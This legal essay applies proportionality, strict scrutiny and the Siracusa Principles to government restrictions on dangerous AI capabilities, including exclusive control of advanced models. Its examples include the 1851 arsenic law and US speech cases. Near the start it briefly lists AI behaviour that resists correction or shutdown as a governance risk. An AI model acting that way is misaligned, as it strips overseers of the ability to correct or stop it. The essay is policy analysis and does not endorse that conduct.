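# Necessity, proportionality and least restrictive means as tests for restricting AI capabilities

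## What the tests ask, and which controls on AI they would judge

Proportionality is a legal test for deciding whether a government may restrict a freedom. The restriction must meet four conditions. It must serve a legitimate aim, meaning a purpose the law accepts as a reason for limiting freedom, such as public safety. It must help achieve that aim (suitability). There must be no milder measure that would achieve the aim as well (necessity). Finally, its benefits must outweigh its harms (proportionality in the strict sense). Courts in the United States apply their own, similar tests. The most demanding, strict scrutiny, requires a "compelling interest" and a close fit between the law and the danger.

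Governments now face these questions over AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists among the risks of general-purpose AI models meaningful help towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. A state might respond by requiring test results to be published. It might also ban everyone except one institution from holding the dangerous capability, but it would need far more evidence to answer the same four questions about such a ban.

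### The four questions applied to arsenic

Until 1851 almost anyone in Britain could buy arsenic. Farmers dipped sheep in it, using four pounds for every hundred animals, doctors prescribed it for skin disease, and households used it to kill rats. It was also colourless, odourless, tasteless and fatal in small doses. The *Sale of Arsenic Regulation Act 1851* introduced the first national controls. *A "Pennurth of Arsenic for Rat Poison"* (Bartrip, 1992) reconstructs the long public argument that preceded the Act.

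The preamble to the 1851 Act gives its aim: "the unrestricted Sale of Arsenic facilitates the Commission of Crime". Preventing murder is a legitimate aim however rare murder may be, so the Act's aim was legitimate even though the numbers were poor. A parliamentary return counted 540 deaths by poison in England and Wales in 1837 and 1838, 185 of them from arsenic, and supporters of regulation quoted it regularly. William Farr, the statistical head of the General Register Office, found in 1841 that poison accounted for 128 of 3,839 violent deaths in selected areas, and arsenic for 15. Bartrip thinks the main danger was accidents at home and at work, although the campaign focused on secret poisoning.

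Whether a measure is suitable depends on its aim. The Act required sellers to record each sale in a book, with the buyer's name, address, occupation and stated purpose. They could not sell to minors, or to strangers unless a witness the seller knew vouched for them and signed. They also had to mix the arsenic with soot or indigo. The book might deter a murderer and would help to catch one. It would not have saved a twenty-month-old boy who, Bartrip recounts, climbed up to an open cupboard in 1845 and died after eating mouse paste. Colouring could help prevent both murders and accidents, since soot is visible in a sugar bowl. However, buyers could get uncoloured arsenic if they said that colouring would spoil it for some non-agricultural use and took at least ten pounds. Such exceptions rarely make a measure fail the suitability test, because the government only has to show that the measure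 contributes to its aim.

The necessity test compares a measure with its alternatives, and the debate over arsenic produced several. A bill of 1819 would have required the word "Poison" on the packet. A label does not burden honest buyers, but it does not hinder a murderer either, so it is less restrictive than the register but also less effective. Farr wanted much stricter rules that would allow poisonous medicines only on prescription and industrial poisons only with an employer's certificate, and would ban arsenic for vermin altogether. John Stuart Mill, who used the sale of poisons as a worked example in *On Liberty* (1859), accepted both labels and a register of buyers. He rejected requiring a medical certificate for every purchase because it would make the article "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to obtain for legitimate uses. He thought a register would barely inconvenience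 honest buyers and would make it much harder to misuse poison undetected.

If Farr's ban on arsenic for vermin would have saved lives that the register could not, the ban passes the necessity test, because the register is no longer an equally effective alternative. A court would then weigh those lives against the loss to every household and farm with rats and no other cheap way to kill them. This is the test of proportionality in the strict sense, and a court may use it to strike down a measure even when nothing milder would work as well.

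### Where the test came from

The proportionality test grew out of Prussian police law. The Prussian General Law of 1794 required the police to take "the necessary measures" for public peace, security and order, and by the 1880s Prussia's Higher Administrative Court was using that clause to annul measures that went too far. In 1886 it held that the police could not make a landowner remove a post at the edge of his property, because lighting it after dark would protect passers-by just as well. The court tested only necessity. In 1953 the jurist Rupprecht Krauss objected that such a test let a negligible public interest justify a severe intrusion so long as nothing milder would serve. West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court made weighing the interests a separate step in a 1958 case about pharmacy regulation. The European Court of Justice began to apply a necessity requirement in 1970, and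 the European Court of Human Rights and the high courts of Canada, South Africa and Israel also took up proportionality. American doctrine developed separately. *All Things in Proportion* (Mathews and Sweet, 2010) describes deep conflict in the US Supreme Court over whether, when and how courts balance rights, while the most powerful constitutional courts elsewhere had settled on a stable procedure.

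### Burden of proof and deference

The burden of proof and the strictness of review often decide a case before the court considers the facts. The side that bears the burden must supply the evidence and loses if it is missing. Under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the government must justify a limit on a right on the balance of probabilities. American courts reviewing an ordinary law that touches no fundamental right ask only whether it is rationally related to a legitimate interest, which may be hypothetical. Given the arsenic figures, a court applying the Canadian test, if it thought a right was at stake, would ask why fifteen deaths among 3,839 justified a national register and how many poisonings the coroners had missed. An American court applying the lenient standard could uphold the Act without considering the figures.

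Deference is a court's readiness to accept the government's factual or predictive judgment instead of forming its own. A court can defer on some questions and not others. In 2004 Israel's Supreme Court reviewed the route of a security barrier that would have separated thousands of West Bank farmers from their fields. The judges accepted that no less harmful route would give the same security, but they weighed the harms themselves instead of leaving that to the military commander. They struck the route down because its small gain in security did not justify so large a harm. Courts could well treat AI restrictions the same way, because an agency that has tested a dangerous model will know more about it than any judge but has no special expertise in how much freedom to give up to reduce the danger.

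The result depends largely on what counts as evidence of danger. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, apply the proportionality test to online platforms that block AI agents, programs that browse and buy on a user's behalf. They would allow restrictions only against "concrete risks", shown either by empirical evidence (incidents, audits and observed misuse) or by anticipatory evidence (safety tests that establish a credible mechanism of harm). Speculative "what if" scenarios do not qualify. They write about private companies and fairly ordinary harms such as fraud. A government that fears a catastrophe that has not yet happened would have to rely mostly on anticipatory evidence.

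### Capabilities, uses and outcomes

Legislators can prohibit what a system is able to do, what people do with it, or the harm that results. Schwab and colleagues, who coded the civilian AI rules of twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China, call these capability, use and outcome prohibitions. A ban on selling arsenic as a plain white powder would be a capability prohibition, a ban on putting it in sweets would be a use prohibition, and the law of homicide would be an outcome prohibition. The equivalents for AI might be a ban on models that can design a dangerous pathogen, a ban on asking any model to design one, and liability for causing an outbreak.

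Enforcing a capability prohibition requires evaluating the model before release. Use prohibitions require policing conduct, and outcome prohibitions require incident reporting and liability. Schwab and colleagues found that existing prohibitions address what an actor does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so enforcement begins only after harm has occurred.

The necessity question would lead one to expect that preference. Prohibiting uses or outcomes leaves the tool available to everyone, so a government that bans the capability itself must explain why it cannot simply punish misuse. Mill wrote that if people bought poisons only to commit murder, it would be right to prohibit their manufacture and sale, but people also want them for innocent and useful purposes, and any restriction affects both uses. He also warned that the state's preventive powers are easier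 to abuse than its power to punish, because someone can portray almost any legitimate freedom as an aid to crime. Both points apply to AI. For example, a model that helps an intruder find security flaws will also help the software's owner find them.

### A ladder of controls

Between leaving a capability alone and reserving it to one holder lie several intermediate measures. In rough order of weight:

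- Disclosure: developers report what a model can do and what has gone wrong with it. The label on the poison bottle is the nearest equivalent.
- Mandatory testing: developers or inspectors must measure dangerous capabilities, usually before release. Outside the European Union, Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction in their sample that places a binding duty of this kind on a model's developer.
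- Safeguards: developers must build in obstacles to misuse, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Soot and indigo did this for arsenic.
- Vetted access: only users whose identity and purpose someone has checked may use the model, much as a stranger needed a witness to buy arsenic.
- Licences for several holders: the state allows a limited number of organisations to develop or hold the capability, under conditions such as security standards and inspection, and shuts out everyone else.
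- Exclusive control: one body alone may develop, hold or operate it.

The order is only rough because testing burdens developers while vetting burdens users, and a safeguard that a large company can afford may ruin a small one. A government can combine measures, as the 1851 Act did with colouring and checks on buyers. Britain's present rules also sort chemicals by danger. The Home Office's *Supplying explosives precursors and poisons* (updated in 2024) sets out separate regimes for "regulated" and "reportable" substances. Members of the public need a licence and photo identification to buy regulated substances above a set concentration, according to the government's guidance *Licensing for home users of poisons and explosive precursors*. A state could treat AI the same way, with exclusive control over one narrow capability and disclosure requirements for the rest. A proposal that skips this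 sorting will have trouble showing that it restricts no more than it must.

### The case for a single holder

The security argument for exclusive control is that if one misuse could kill millions of people, the state cannot wait for a first case before adjusting the rules. Each additional holder of the capability adds risk, because a thief may steal the model, an insider may sell it, or a careless team may leak it. If each holder independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year among *n* holders is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an illustrative *p* of 1 per cent, the annual risk is 1 per cent for one holder and 9.6 per cent for ten. Over ten years, the risks are 9.6 per cent and 63 per cent respectively.

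On this view, competition makes matters worse because holders racing one another have reason to cut corners, so *p* rises along with *n*. A single holder has no rival to beat, and it gives inspectors one site to watch and the public one institution to hold responsible.

An opponent of exclusive control could use the same formula. Ten holders with a risk of 0.1 per cent each produce almost the same total risk as one holder at 1 per cent. If licensing conditions could cut each holder's risk tenfold, a licensing scheme would protect the public as well as a monopoly does, and exclusive control would fail the necessity test. The number *n* also has to count everyone who has the capability, with or without permission, so a legal monopoly achieves little if a comparable open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, is already circulating. A sole holder may also have a higher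 *p* than any of the ten would have had, because it is the obvious target for thieves and because, if its leaders misuse the capability, nobody else has an equal one to resist them with.

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, published in October 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed an institution based on the security argument. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a contested term for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A treaty would create the consortium and make it the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, while others could still build narrow systems for particular tasks. Hausenloy and his colleagues argued that audits of finished models come too late, because a system may improve rapidly during training, and that states control biological weapons without first having to engineer them.

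The scheme used computing power to measure danger. National authorities would monitor and audit training runs above a lower threshold, and runs above a higher one would be "prohibited by default". The suggested limit for the moratorium was 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the individual calculations that make up training, and cloud companies in member states would have to block anything larger. *Taking control* (2023), published the same month, proposed the same consortium and added that a global cap on computing power would let the consortium study dangerous systems without a race.

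Hausenloy and colleagues made several concessions that a court would focus on. They accepted that computing power might become a poor guide to capability as algorithms improve, in which case the threshold would have to fall and cover more people. They acknowledged a lack of substantial evidence for the safer designs that the consortium was meant to pursue. They also granted that a diversity of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and they offered a variant with fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, at some loss of security and control. That variant resembles a system with several licence holders, so anyone defending the single facility would have to show how much security the variant would lose.

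They left political feasibility aside, and governments did not create the consortium. In mid-2026 Schwab and colleagues still described the most capable models as coming mostly from developers in the United States and China. Some laws did adopt computing thresholds, but for lighter purposes. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and places extra obligations on its provider. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold for "frontier" models at 10²⁶ operations and imposes duties concerning catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents. These thresholds are ten and a hundred times the limit proposed for the moratorium, and a developer who crosses either may continue training.

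## Strict scrutiny in the United States and whether it covers AI models

Developers would probably sue if Congress barred them from exceeding a computing threshold, rather than only imposing duties on those who exceed it. The result would depend heavily on which of three standards the court applied. American judges first decide what kind of freedom a law restricts and on what grounds, rather than asking the same four questions about every restriction. That decision determines how good the government's reasons must be and who has to prove them.

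### Three levels of review

Courts apply rational-basis review to ordinary economic regulation. This lenient test requires a law to have a rational link to a legitimate purpose, and the challenger must show that the link is missing. Winkler (2006), in *Fatal in Theory and Strict in Fact*, records the widespread belief that nearly every law passes.

Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws that burden speech without regard to its content, such as a limit on the volume of amplified music. The government must show that the law advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

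Strict scrutiny applies when a law restricts speech because of its topic or message, discriminates by race, or limits certain other fundamental rights. The government must then have a compelling interest, and the law must be narrowly tailored, meaning it covers neither more nor less activity than the danger requires. Courts often phrase this as requiring the least restrictive means.

Strict scrutiny has no separate step for proportionality in the strict sense. A law stands once the government has shown a compelling interest and proved that no less restrictive measure would work, whereas a court using proportionality could still strike it down if its harm to the right outweighed its benefit. In practice, American judges do some weighing earlier, when they decide whether an interest is compelling and whether a less restrictive measure works well enough. Richard Fallon's *Strict Judicial Scrutiny*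 identifies at least three versions of the test, and it is not always clear which one the Supreme Court will use.

### Proof of harm in the video game case

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court considered California's ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors. The Court held that games are speech and that the ban restricted them because of their content. California therefore had to identify an "actual problem" and show that restricting speech was necessary to solve it. The state admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to children. The Court rejected its argument that a legislature may predict such a link when studies conflict, because under strict scrutiny the state bears the risk of uncertainty and "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

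Nearly all the studies showed only correlation, and the effects were tiny. In one, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The psychologist California mainly relied on had conceded that television violence had effects of about the same size, and that children showed the same effects after watching Bugs Bunny or looking at a picture of a gun. To restrict an AI model under this standard, a government would need experiments showing that the model itself lets people do more than they already can with search engines, textbooks and other models.

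The law also fitted its purpose badly. It was underinclusive because it did not cover cartoons, and because any parent, aunt or uncle could give a child the forbidden game. The Court thought the failure to cover other media was enough to defeat the law, since a state that ignores equal dangers may have some other motive. The law was also overinclusive because it restricted children whose parents did not object, although California said it was helping parents.

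The video game industry already had a milder measure in place, voluntary age ratings. Justice Breyer, dissenting, noted that about 20 per cent of under-17s could still buy games rated for older players. The majority replied that the government has no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point by which its goals are advanced". That reasoning is less suited to weapons, because few judges would dismiss the remaining risk as marginal if an AI model's safeguards stopped only four out of five attempts to build something that could kill millions.

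Justice Alito voted against the law only because it was vague. He warned his colleagues not to assume that a new technology is fundamentally the same as an old one, and not to hastily dismiss the judgment of legislators who might understand it better.

### Deference on national security

A year earlier the Court had accepted much weaker proof. Justia's online edition of *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) describes a challenge to the federal crime of giving "material support" to foreign terrorist organisations. The challengers wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party to resolve disputes under international law and to petition the United Nations. The government argued that the law regulated conduct and so deserved only intermediate scrutiny. The Court held that a "more demanding standard" applied because the conduct consisted of communicating a message, but it still upheld the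 law, six to three.

Congress had found that any contribution to such a group helps its crimes, and the executive branch agreed. The judges deferred to that finding because they lacked expertise in security, and because conclusions in that field must often rest on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence". They still decided for themselves what the First Amendment means. They also stressed that Congress had left people free to speak independently in favour of the groups. In dissent, Breyer argued that the government had not shown how banning this peaceful teaching would reduce terrorism.

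Justices Scalia and Kennedy were in the majority in both cases, so a change of judges cannot fully explain the difference. One case concerned a state law on children's entertainment, and the other concerned a federal law on terrorism. A federal law against AI models that help build weapons would be more like the terrorism law, and the government would argue this in court. A challenger could reply that the Kurdish and Tamil groups in the terrorism case had already carried out numerous attacks, whereas the government would be predicting what a model's users might do.

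In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court accepted Congress's prediction of a harm that might not yet have occurred. Congress had made it unlawful to distribute TikTok, which had 170 million American users, unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold the American operation. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because one of the government's reasons, keeping users' personal data from China, was unrelated to what people said in their videos. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data. The Court answered that judges owe "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress", and that the company had given no basis for rejecting the government's inference, even if China had not yet used its access.

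TikTok proposed milder measures, including disclosure requirements, limits on data sharing and a security agreement it had negotiated with officials. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government did not have to choose the least restrictive of these. But the Court noted that the government had not ignored milder approaches "already proven effective", and contrasted this with an earlier case in which a state lost because it had not considered measures that had worked elsewhere. An AI regulator would be wise to record the alternatives it tried or studied.

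The law would probably have survived strict scrutiny too. The D.C. Circuit (2024), the appeals court that heard the case first, assumed that strict scrutiny applied and upheld the law anyway. Justice Gorsuch doubted that the law was content-neutral, but he found that the government's interest was compelling and that the law was appropriately tailored to it, partly because officials had spent years exploring alternatives with the company.

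The Supreme Court relied only on the public record and set aside the government's classified evidence. Justice Gorsuch approved, since a party normally has the right to see and rebut the evidence against it. The Court did not rule out secret evidence in every case, but an agency whose best proof of danger is a classified test of a model could not count on using it.

### How often laws survive

Winkler found that federal courts upheld the challenged law in 30 per cent of strict scrutiny applications between 1990 and 2003, although law students had learned for decades that the test was "fatal in fact". He collected every published federal decision that applied the test in that period. The Supreme Court had applied it 12 times and the lower federal courts 447 times in final rulings. The share of laws upheld was close to 60 per cent in religious liberty cases and averaged 24 per cent in the other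 areas.

Nearly half of federal laws survived strict scrutiny, while courts struck down most state laws and almost all local ones. This suggests that an AI restriction would be more likely to survive if Congress passed it than if a state legislature did, although federal laws may also differ from local ones in subject and quality of drafting. Winkler found that the survival rate fell from 40 per cent in the early 1990s to 20 per cent in the early 2000s. The count ends more than twenty years ago and includes no law about AI, so it cannot be used to estimate an AI law's chances, but it does show that a law can survive strict scrutiny.

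### Source code and the encryption cases

A court would reach these standards only if an AI restriction burdened speech, which may depend on the part of the AI system being restricted. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the United States treated encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project, argued that the rule stopped him from teaching and publishing his work. In 1996 a federal district court agreed with him that software could be speech (Mark and Scher, *Governing AI R&D*, 2025). On appeal in 1999, the Ninth Circuit did not extend that protection to object code, the form of a program that a machine executes and people do not normally read.

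In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code does when they assess the government's reasons for regulating it. Courts have since given a lot of weight to what software does. Mark and Scher list rulings in favour of controls on software that breaks copyright locks and software for making untraceable guns, and a ruling that let a prosecution proceed over the export of a nuclear reactor simulator. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

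By this reasoning, Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms that developers use to train and run models, because people write them, usually in the programming language Python, and discuss them with one another. Protection would be most certain at universities, since a company's algorithms are also its property and courts may treat them differently.

In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) would give algorithms less protection because he regards most of them as instructions for doing something. Lower courts have generally applied intermediate scrutiny to laws against spreading instructions, and have let governments punish people for distributing directions for tax evasion, drug manufacture and contract killing.

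### Model weights

A model's abilities depend largely on its weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief who copies the weights has the model, so a scheme of exclusive control would need to secure them above all. The two analyses reach opposite results about weights.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights, because nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one, and the numbers direct a machine instead of informing a person, much like object code. Paradis quotes a similar, earlier argument by Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein that no human writes a model's weights or can read them.

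Paradis replies that weights are data, and that in a large language model the data represent a body of human speech. Developers choose which texts go into training and how much each should count, as an editor chooses what goes into an anthology. A model trained only on transcripts from Fox News would give quite different answers from one trained only on transcripts from MSNBC. He does not think it matters that people cannot read weights, because they cannot read the pits on a CD-ROM either. He concludes that laws on the size, development and distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny. His argument covers only language models, and he thinks a model of protein folding would have whatever protection scientific data have.

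The CD-ROM comparison is weak because a disc player reproduces a recording that somebody made, while a language model can produce text that nobody has written. Paradis acknowledges this difference but finds nothing in existing doctrine that makes it decisive. His argument from selection is stronger, at least against a law that dictates which opinions developers include.

Even if weights are speech, strict scrutiny does not automatically apply. In the TikTok case, six months after his article, the Supreme Court assumed that the law burdened speech but applied only intermediate scrutiny, because the law did not depend on content. A limit on computing power could also count as content-neutral. A ban on models that can explain how to make a pathogen looks more like a restriction on content, because it refers to a topic. Legislators who describe the dangerous capability more precisely fit the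 law more closely to the danger, but they also make strict scrutiny more likely.

### Outputs

Salib has also argued, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, that the First Amendment does not protect the text a model generates. A federal judge took a similar view, at least provisionally, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. She doubted that any human "expressive choice" lay behind the chatbot's words. The parties later settled.

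*AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, criticizes that ruling and argues that the First Amendment protects AI outputs in two ways. First, the public has a right to receive information whatever its source. In 1965, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made Americans return a postcard before the Post Office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Second, developers have a right of editorial control, which they exercise in selecting training data and deciding what a model should refuse to say. Barthold compares them to Jackson Pollock, who did not know where every drop of paint would land but still made protected art.

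The editorial control argument is weaker for dangerous capabilities. Barthold cites companies' efforts to block hacking instructions and illegal weapons as examples of editorial choice, but a weapon recipe that gets past those filters is something the company chose not to publish. The user's right to receive information is a stronger basis for protection because it does not depend on the company's choices. However, a model's answer may have no human author, unlike the propaganda from China, and Barthold admits that the Supreme Court has sometimes described the right to hear as completing someone else's right to speak.

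Mark and Scher take the middle position that a model has no speech rights of its own, but a person who uses one to write is still speaking. They think a rule requiring developers to filter out instructions for biological weapons could well face strict scrutiny, and that the government could satisfy that test by relying on the Humanitarian Law Project decision. They are less confident that rules meant to prevent loss of human control over AI would survive, because some judges may find that danger too abstract.

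### Access through a server

Most people use the leading models by sending text to the developer's servers and receiving an answer, so they never possess the weights. A government can therefore cut off a model's users without deciding whether weights are speech, but it must still consider the users' own rights. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court accepted that banning a platform with 170 million users burdened their expression, even though the law imposed no duties on them.

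Mark and Scher consider a rule that requires official approval before a developer may offer access to be an administrative prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before speaking. Courts allow such schemes if officials apply clear standards, decide promptly, are subject to judicial review and bear the burden of justifying a refusal. A scheme that regulates only the time, place and manner of speech, regardless of content, does not need these safeguards. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for AI models could meet the conditions, but they worry that agencies work too slowly to keep up with the technology. They also expect that Congress would have to pass a new statute, because courts would not read such a broad power into an old one.

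### Hardware

Chips and data centres are the easiest to restrict. Mark and Scher treat hardware as outside the First Amendment, so on their view a general limit on buying or using chips would face rational-basis review.

A legislature cannot always avoid a speech claim by regulating the equipment, though. Barthold recalls that Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that newspapers used in bulk, argued that it was not regulating speech, and lost. A chip rule that applied to every large computing job would be safer from a speech claim than one that singled out language models. The computing limit that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed falls between the two. It caps the number of calculations, as a rule about machines might, but its purpose is to limit the models that result. Paradis would apply strict scrutiny to any law that targets a language model's size.

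### Secrecy for AI research

Exclusive control would achieve little if a published paper let others rebuild the capability. A government might therefore classify AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act does with information about nuclear weapons. Under that Act, some information is "born secret", or classified from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person works outside government.

Mark and Scher argue that enforcing such a scheme against researchers would be a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication. Courts presume that these bans are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused the government's request to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Lawyers take from the case the test that a court may block publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage",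 so a general appeal to national security is not enough.

This test is much harder to meet than the one in Humanitarian Law Project, where the government did not have to show that an attack was imminent. One district court did stop a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but no higher court ruled on the decision. Mark and Scher point out that the government had direct evidence of what such a bomb could do. Writing in September 2025, they thought the government had no comparable evidence for AI, and they saw no clear precedent for restraining publication because of a speculative risk, even a risk to human survival.

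Their argument is strongest for academic papers on general methods, such as a technique that makes all models more efficient. Most uses of such a technique are harmless, and any damage would depend on many later steps by other people. A government would have a better case against a document that gave complete instructions for one particular weapon, because it could test the instructions and show a judge the result.

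### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana has written a version of strict scrutiny into statute, so a challenger there may not need to prove that a model is speech. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government restrictions on privately owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The Act defines these resources to include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, so chips, which have the weakest claim under the First Amendment, come under the same test as code.

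The Act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. It gives four examples:

- ensuring that operators of critical infrastructure under AI control have a risk management policy
- addressing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes
- preventing or abating nuisances from data centres

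Weapons of mass destruction do not appear, but the list is not exhaustive and a court would hardly reject them.

The protection binds only the state and its counties, cities and towns, so Congress could still impose exclusive control in Montana. It covers only lawful purposes, and a later legislature could try to make a particular purpose unlawful. Intellectual property law continues to apply.

The wording of the test, now in the Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), is also ambiguous. The test covers restrictions on computing, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". This could mean that every such restriction infringes those rights, or that the test applies only to restrictions that do. Under the second reading, a challenger would first have to prove the infringement, and the parties would again have to argue about code and weights.

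### What the government would have to prove for exclusive control

Exclusive control combines several restrictions. The state would have to bar everyone except one holder from running the largest training jobs, possessing the weights and offering access to the model, and perhaps from publishing the methods. A court could apply a different standard to each restriction.

If no speech is at stake, as is most likely for a general rule on chips, the challengers would have the burden of showing that no legitimate purpose could rationally support a single holder. They would almost certainly fail, because preventing theft and accidents is a legitimate purpose and having fewer holders is a rational way to pursue it. The government would not have to prove that one holder is safer than ten.

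Under intermediate scrutiny the government must support its case with substantial evidence, but it may rely on reasonable predictions. It could argue, as it did about TikTok, that it need not wait for the harm to occur. It would have difficulty defending the breadth of the measure. The TikTok law let the platform continue under a new owner, but exclusive control would shut out every other developer, whatever precautions they took. The government would have to show evidence that excluding them does not burden substantially more speech than necessary, and explain why it passed over any licensing system that had already worked.

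Strict scrutiny would require the government to prove that each milder measure would fall short, including safeguards, vetted access and licences for several holders. It would also have to explain any gap in coverage. If it restricted access to one company's model while equally capable open-weight models remained legal, a court could doubt its motive, as the Supreme Court doubted California's when the state banned the sale of violent video games to minors but did not restrict cartoons.

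The choice of holder would also raise an issue, because a law that favours one speaker over others faces strict scrutiny when it reflects a preference for certain content. The Supreme Court allowed the government to single out TikTok because the company had a special characteristic, its exposure to a foreign adversary. The government would need to identify a comparable characteristic that distinguishes the chosen holder from every other developer, such as a measurably better security record.

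Exclusive control also fits poorly with the rules that make licensing lawful. A licensing system is defensible because applicants who meet clear standards can get a licence, whereas under exclusive control every applicant but one would be refused, however safe. Mark and Scher warn that, if the First Amendment protects AI, outright prohibitions on development come close to a classic prior restraint. In that case the government would have to prove that the particular models and papers it wanted to suppress, not just AI in general, would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

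## The Siracusa Principles and European Union proportionality review

American courts first ask what kind of freedom a law restricts, so an AI rule that avoids speech may escape serious review. Under international human rights law, a state that limits a right listed in a treaty must justify the limit. The main treaty here, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, allows "necessary" limits on several rights, including freedom of expression, but does not define "necessary". The Siracusa Principles of 1984 propose a definition. The European Union has its own proportionality test, which its judges apply sometimes very leniently and sometimes very strictly.

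### Who wrote the Principles and what legal weight they have

Thirty-one experts in international law met in Siracusa, Sicily, in the spring of 1984. According to the International Commission of Jurists' *Siracusa Principles*, they wanted to identify the purposes of the limits on rights in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the general rules for interpreting those limits. The Commission, a non-governmental body of judges and lawyers, sponsored the meeting with two academic institutes. The Dutch government then sent the principles to the UN Secretary-General, and the UN circulated them with the *Note verbale dated 84/08/24 from the Permanent Representative of the Netherlands* (1984).

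No state signed or ratified the Principles, so they are not binding on their own. Lawyers cite them because they interpret the Covenant, which binds the states that are party to it. *The Tradition of Human Rights Limitation Conditions and Safeguards in International Law*, a briefing for negotiators of a UN cybercrime treaty, counts 173 parties to the Covenant and calls the Principles influential. It finds the same basic conditions in the other main human rights treaties. In 1986, another group of experts adopted the Limburg Principles, a parallel text on economic and social rights.

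### Limits on rights in ordinary times

Paragraph 10 of the UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985) sets four conditions for a limit on a right to be "necessary". The limit must rest on a ground that the Covenant recognises, respond to "a pressing public or social need", pursue a legitimate aim and be proportionate to that aim. The state must assess necessity on "objective considerations". Under paragraph 11 it may use "no more restrictive means than are required" for its purpose, and under paragraph 12 it bears the burden of justifying the limit. The limit must also come from a clear and public law, and people must be able to challenge its abuse.

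Paragraph 11 ties the choice of means to the purpose, so the outcome depends heavily on how the state describes that purpose. Suppose a government allows only one agency to have models that can design pathogens. If its purpose is to make an engineered epidemic much less likely, licences for several secure laboratories might be enough. If its purpose is to ensure that no private laboratory can ever leak such a model, only a monopoly will achieve it. A tribunal that accepted the second description without question would have decided the case before comparing any alternatives, so it would need to ask whether the wider purpose also responds to a pressing need.

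The Principles define national security narrowly. A state may invoke it only when force, or a threat of force, endangers the country's survival, territory or political independence. Local or isolated threats to law and order do not count. Helping a hostile army or a terrorist group build a biological weapon would probably qualify, but helping fraudsters would not. An accidental pathogen leak might not qualify either, however many people it killed, because an accident is not a use of force.

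Public safety covers accidents more easily, since the Principles define it as protection against danger to people's lives, physical integrity or property. However, the Covenant does not list it among the grounds for restricting expression, which are the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and public morals. A state that banned the publication of model weights to prevent laboratory accidents could rely on public health, which the Principles allow for measures "specifically aimed at preventing disease or injury". It would have more trouble finding a ground for a ban meant to prevent damage to property.

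### The stricter rule for emergencies

The Covenant also lets states suspend, or "derogate from", some of their obligations in a public emergency. The danger must be exceptional and "actual or imminent", and it must threaten the life of the nation. It must affect the whole population and threaten people's physical integrity, the country's independence or territory, or the basic working of its institutions. The government must officially proclaim the emergency and notify the other parties to the Covenant.

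Each emergency measure must then be strictly necessary. Paragraph 54 requires an "actual, clear, present, or imminent danger" and forbids measures imposed "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". Under paragraph 53, a state may not use an emergency measure if an ordinary limit on rights would deal with the threat. The legislature must review the need for these measures promptly and periodically, and the national authorities' judgment "cannot be accepted as conclusive".

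Forecasts about future AI models would not meet this standard. A government would have a better case if officials had found in testing that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and knew that its developer would publish the weights the following week. An order to stop publication might then qualify as an emergency measure. Permanent exclusive control would not qualify, because a state must end its derogation as soon as the emergency allows.

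Paragraph 54 applies only to emergencies, although opponents of AI controls may want to quote it against every restriction that rests on prediction. An ordinary limit must respond to a pressing need and have objective reasons, but the Principles do not require the danger to be imminent. A state with evidence of a serious but more distant danger would therefore do better to pass an ordinary law and defend it under paragraphs 10 to 12.

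### General Comment 34: a precise threat

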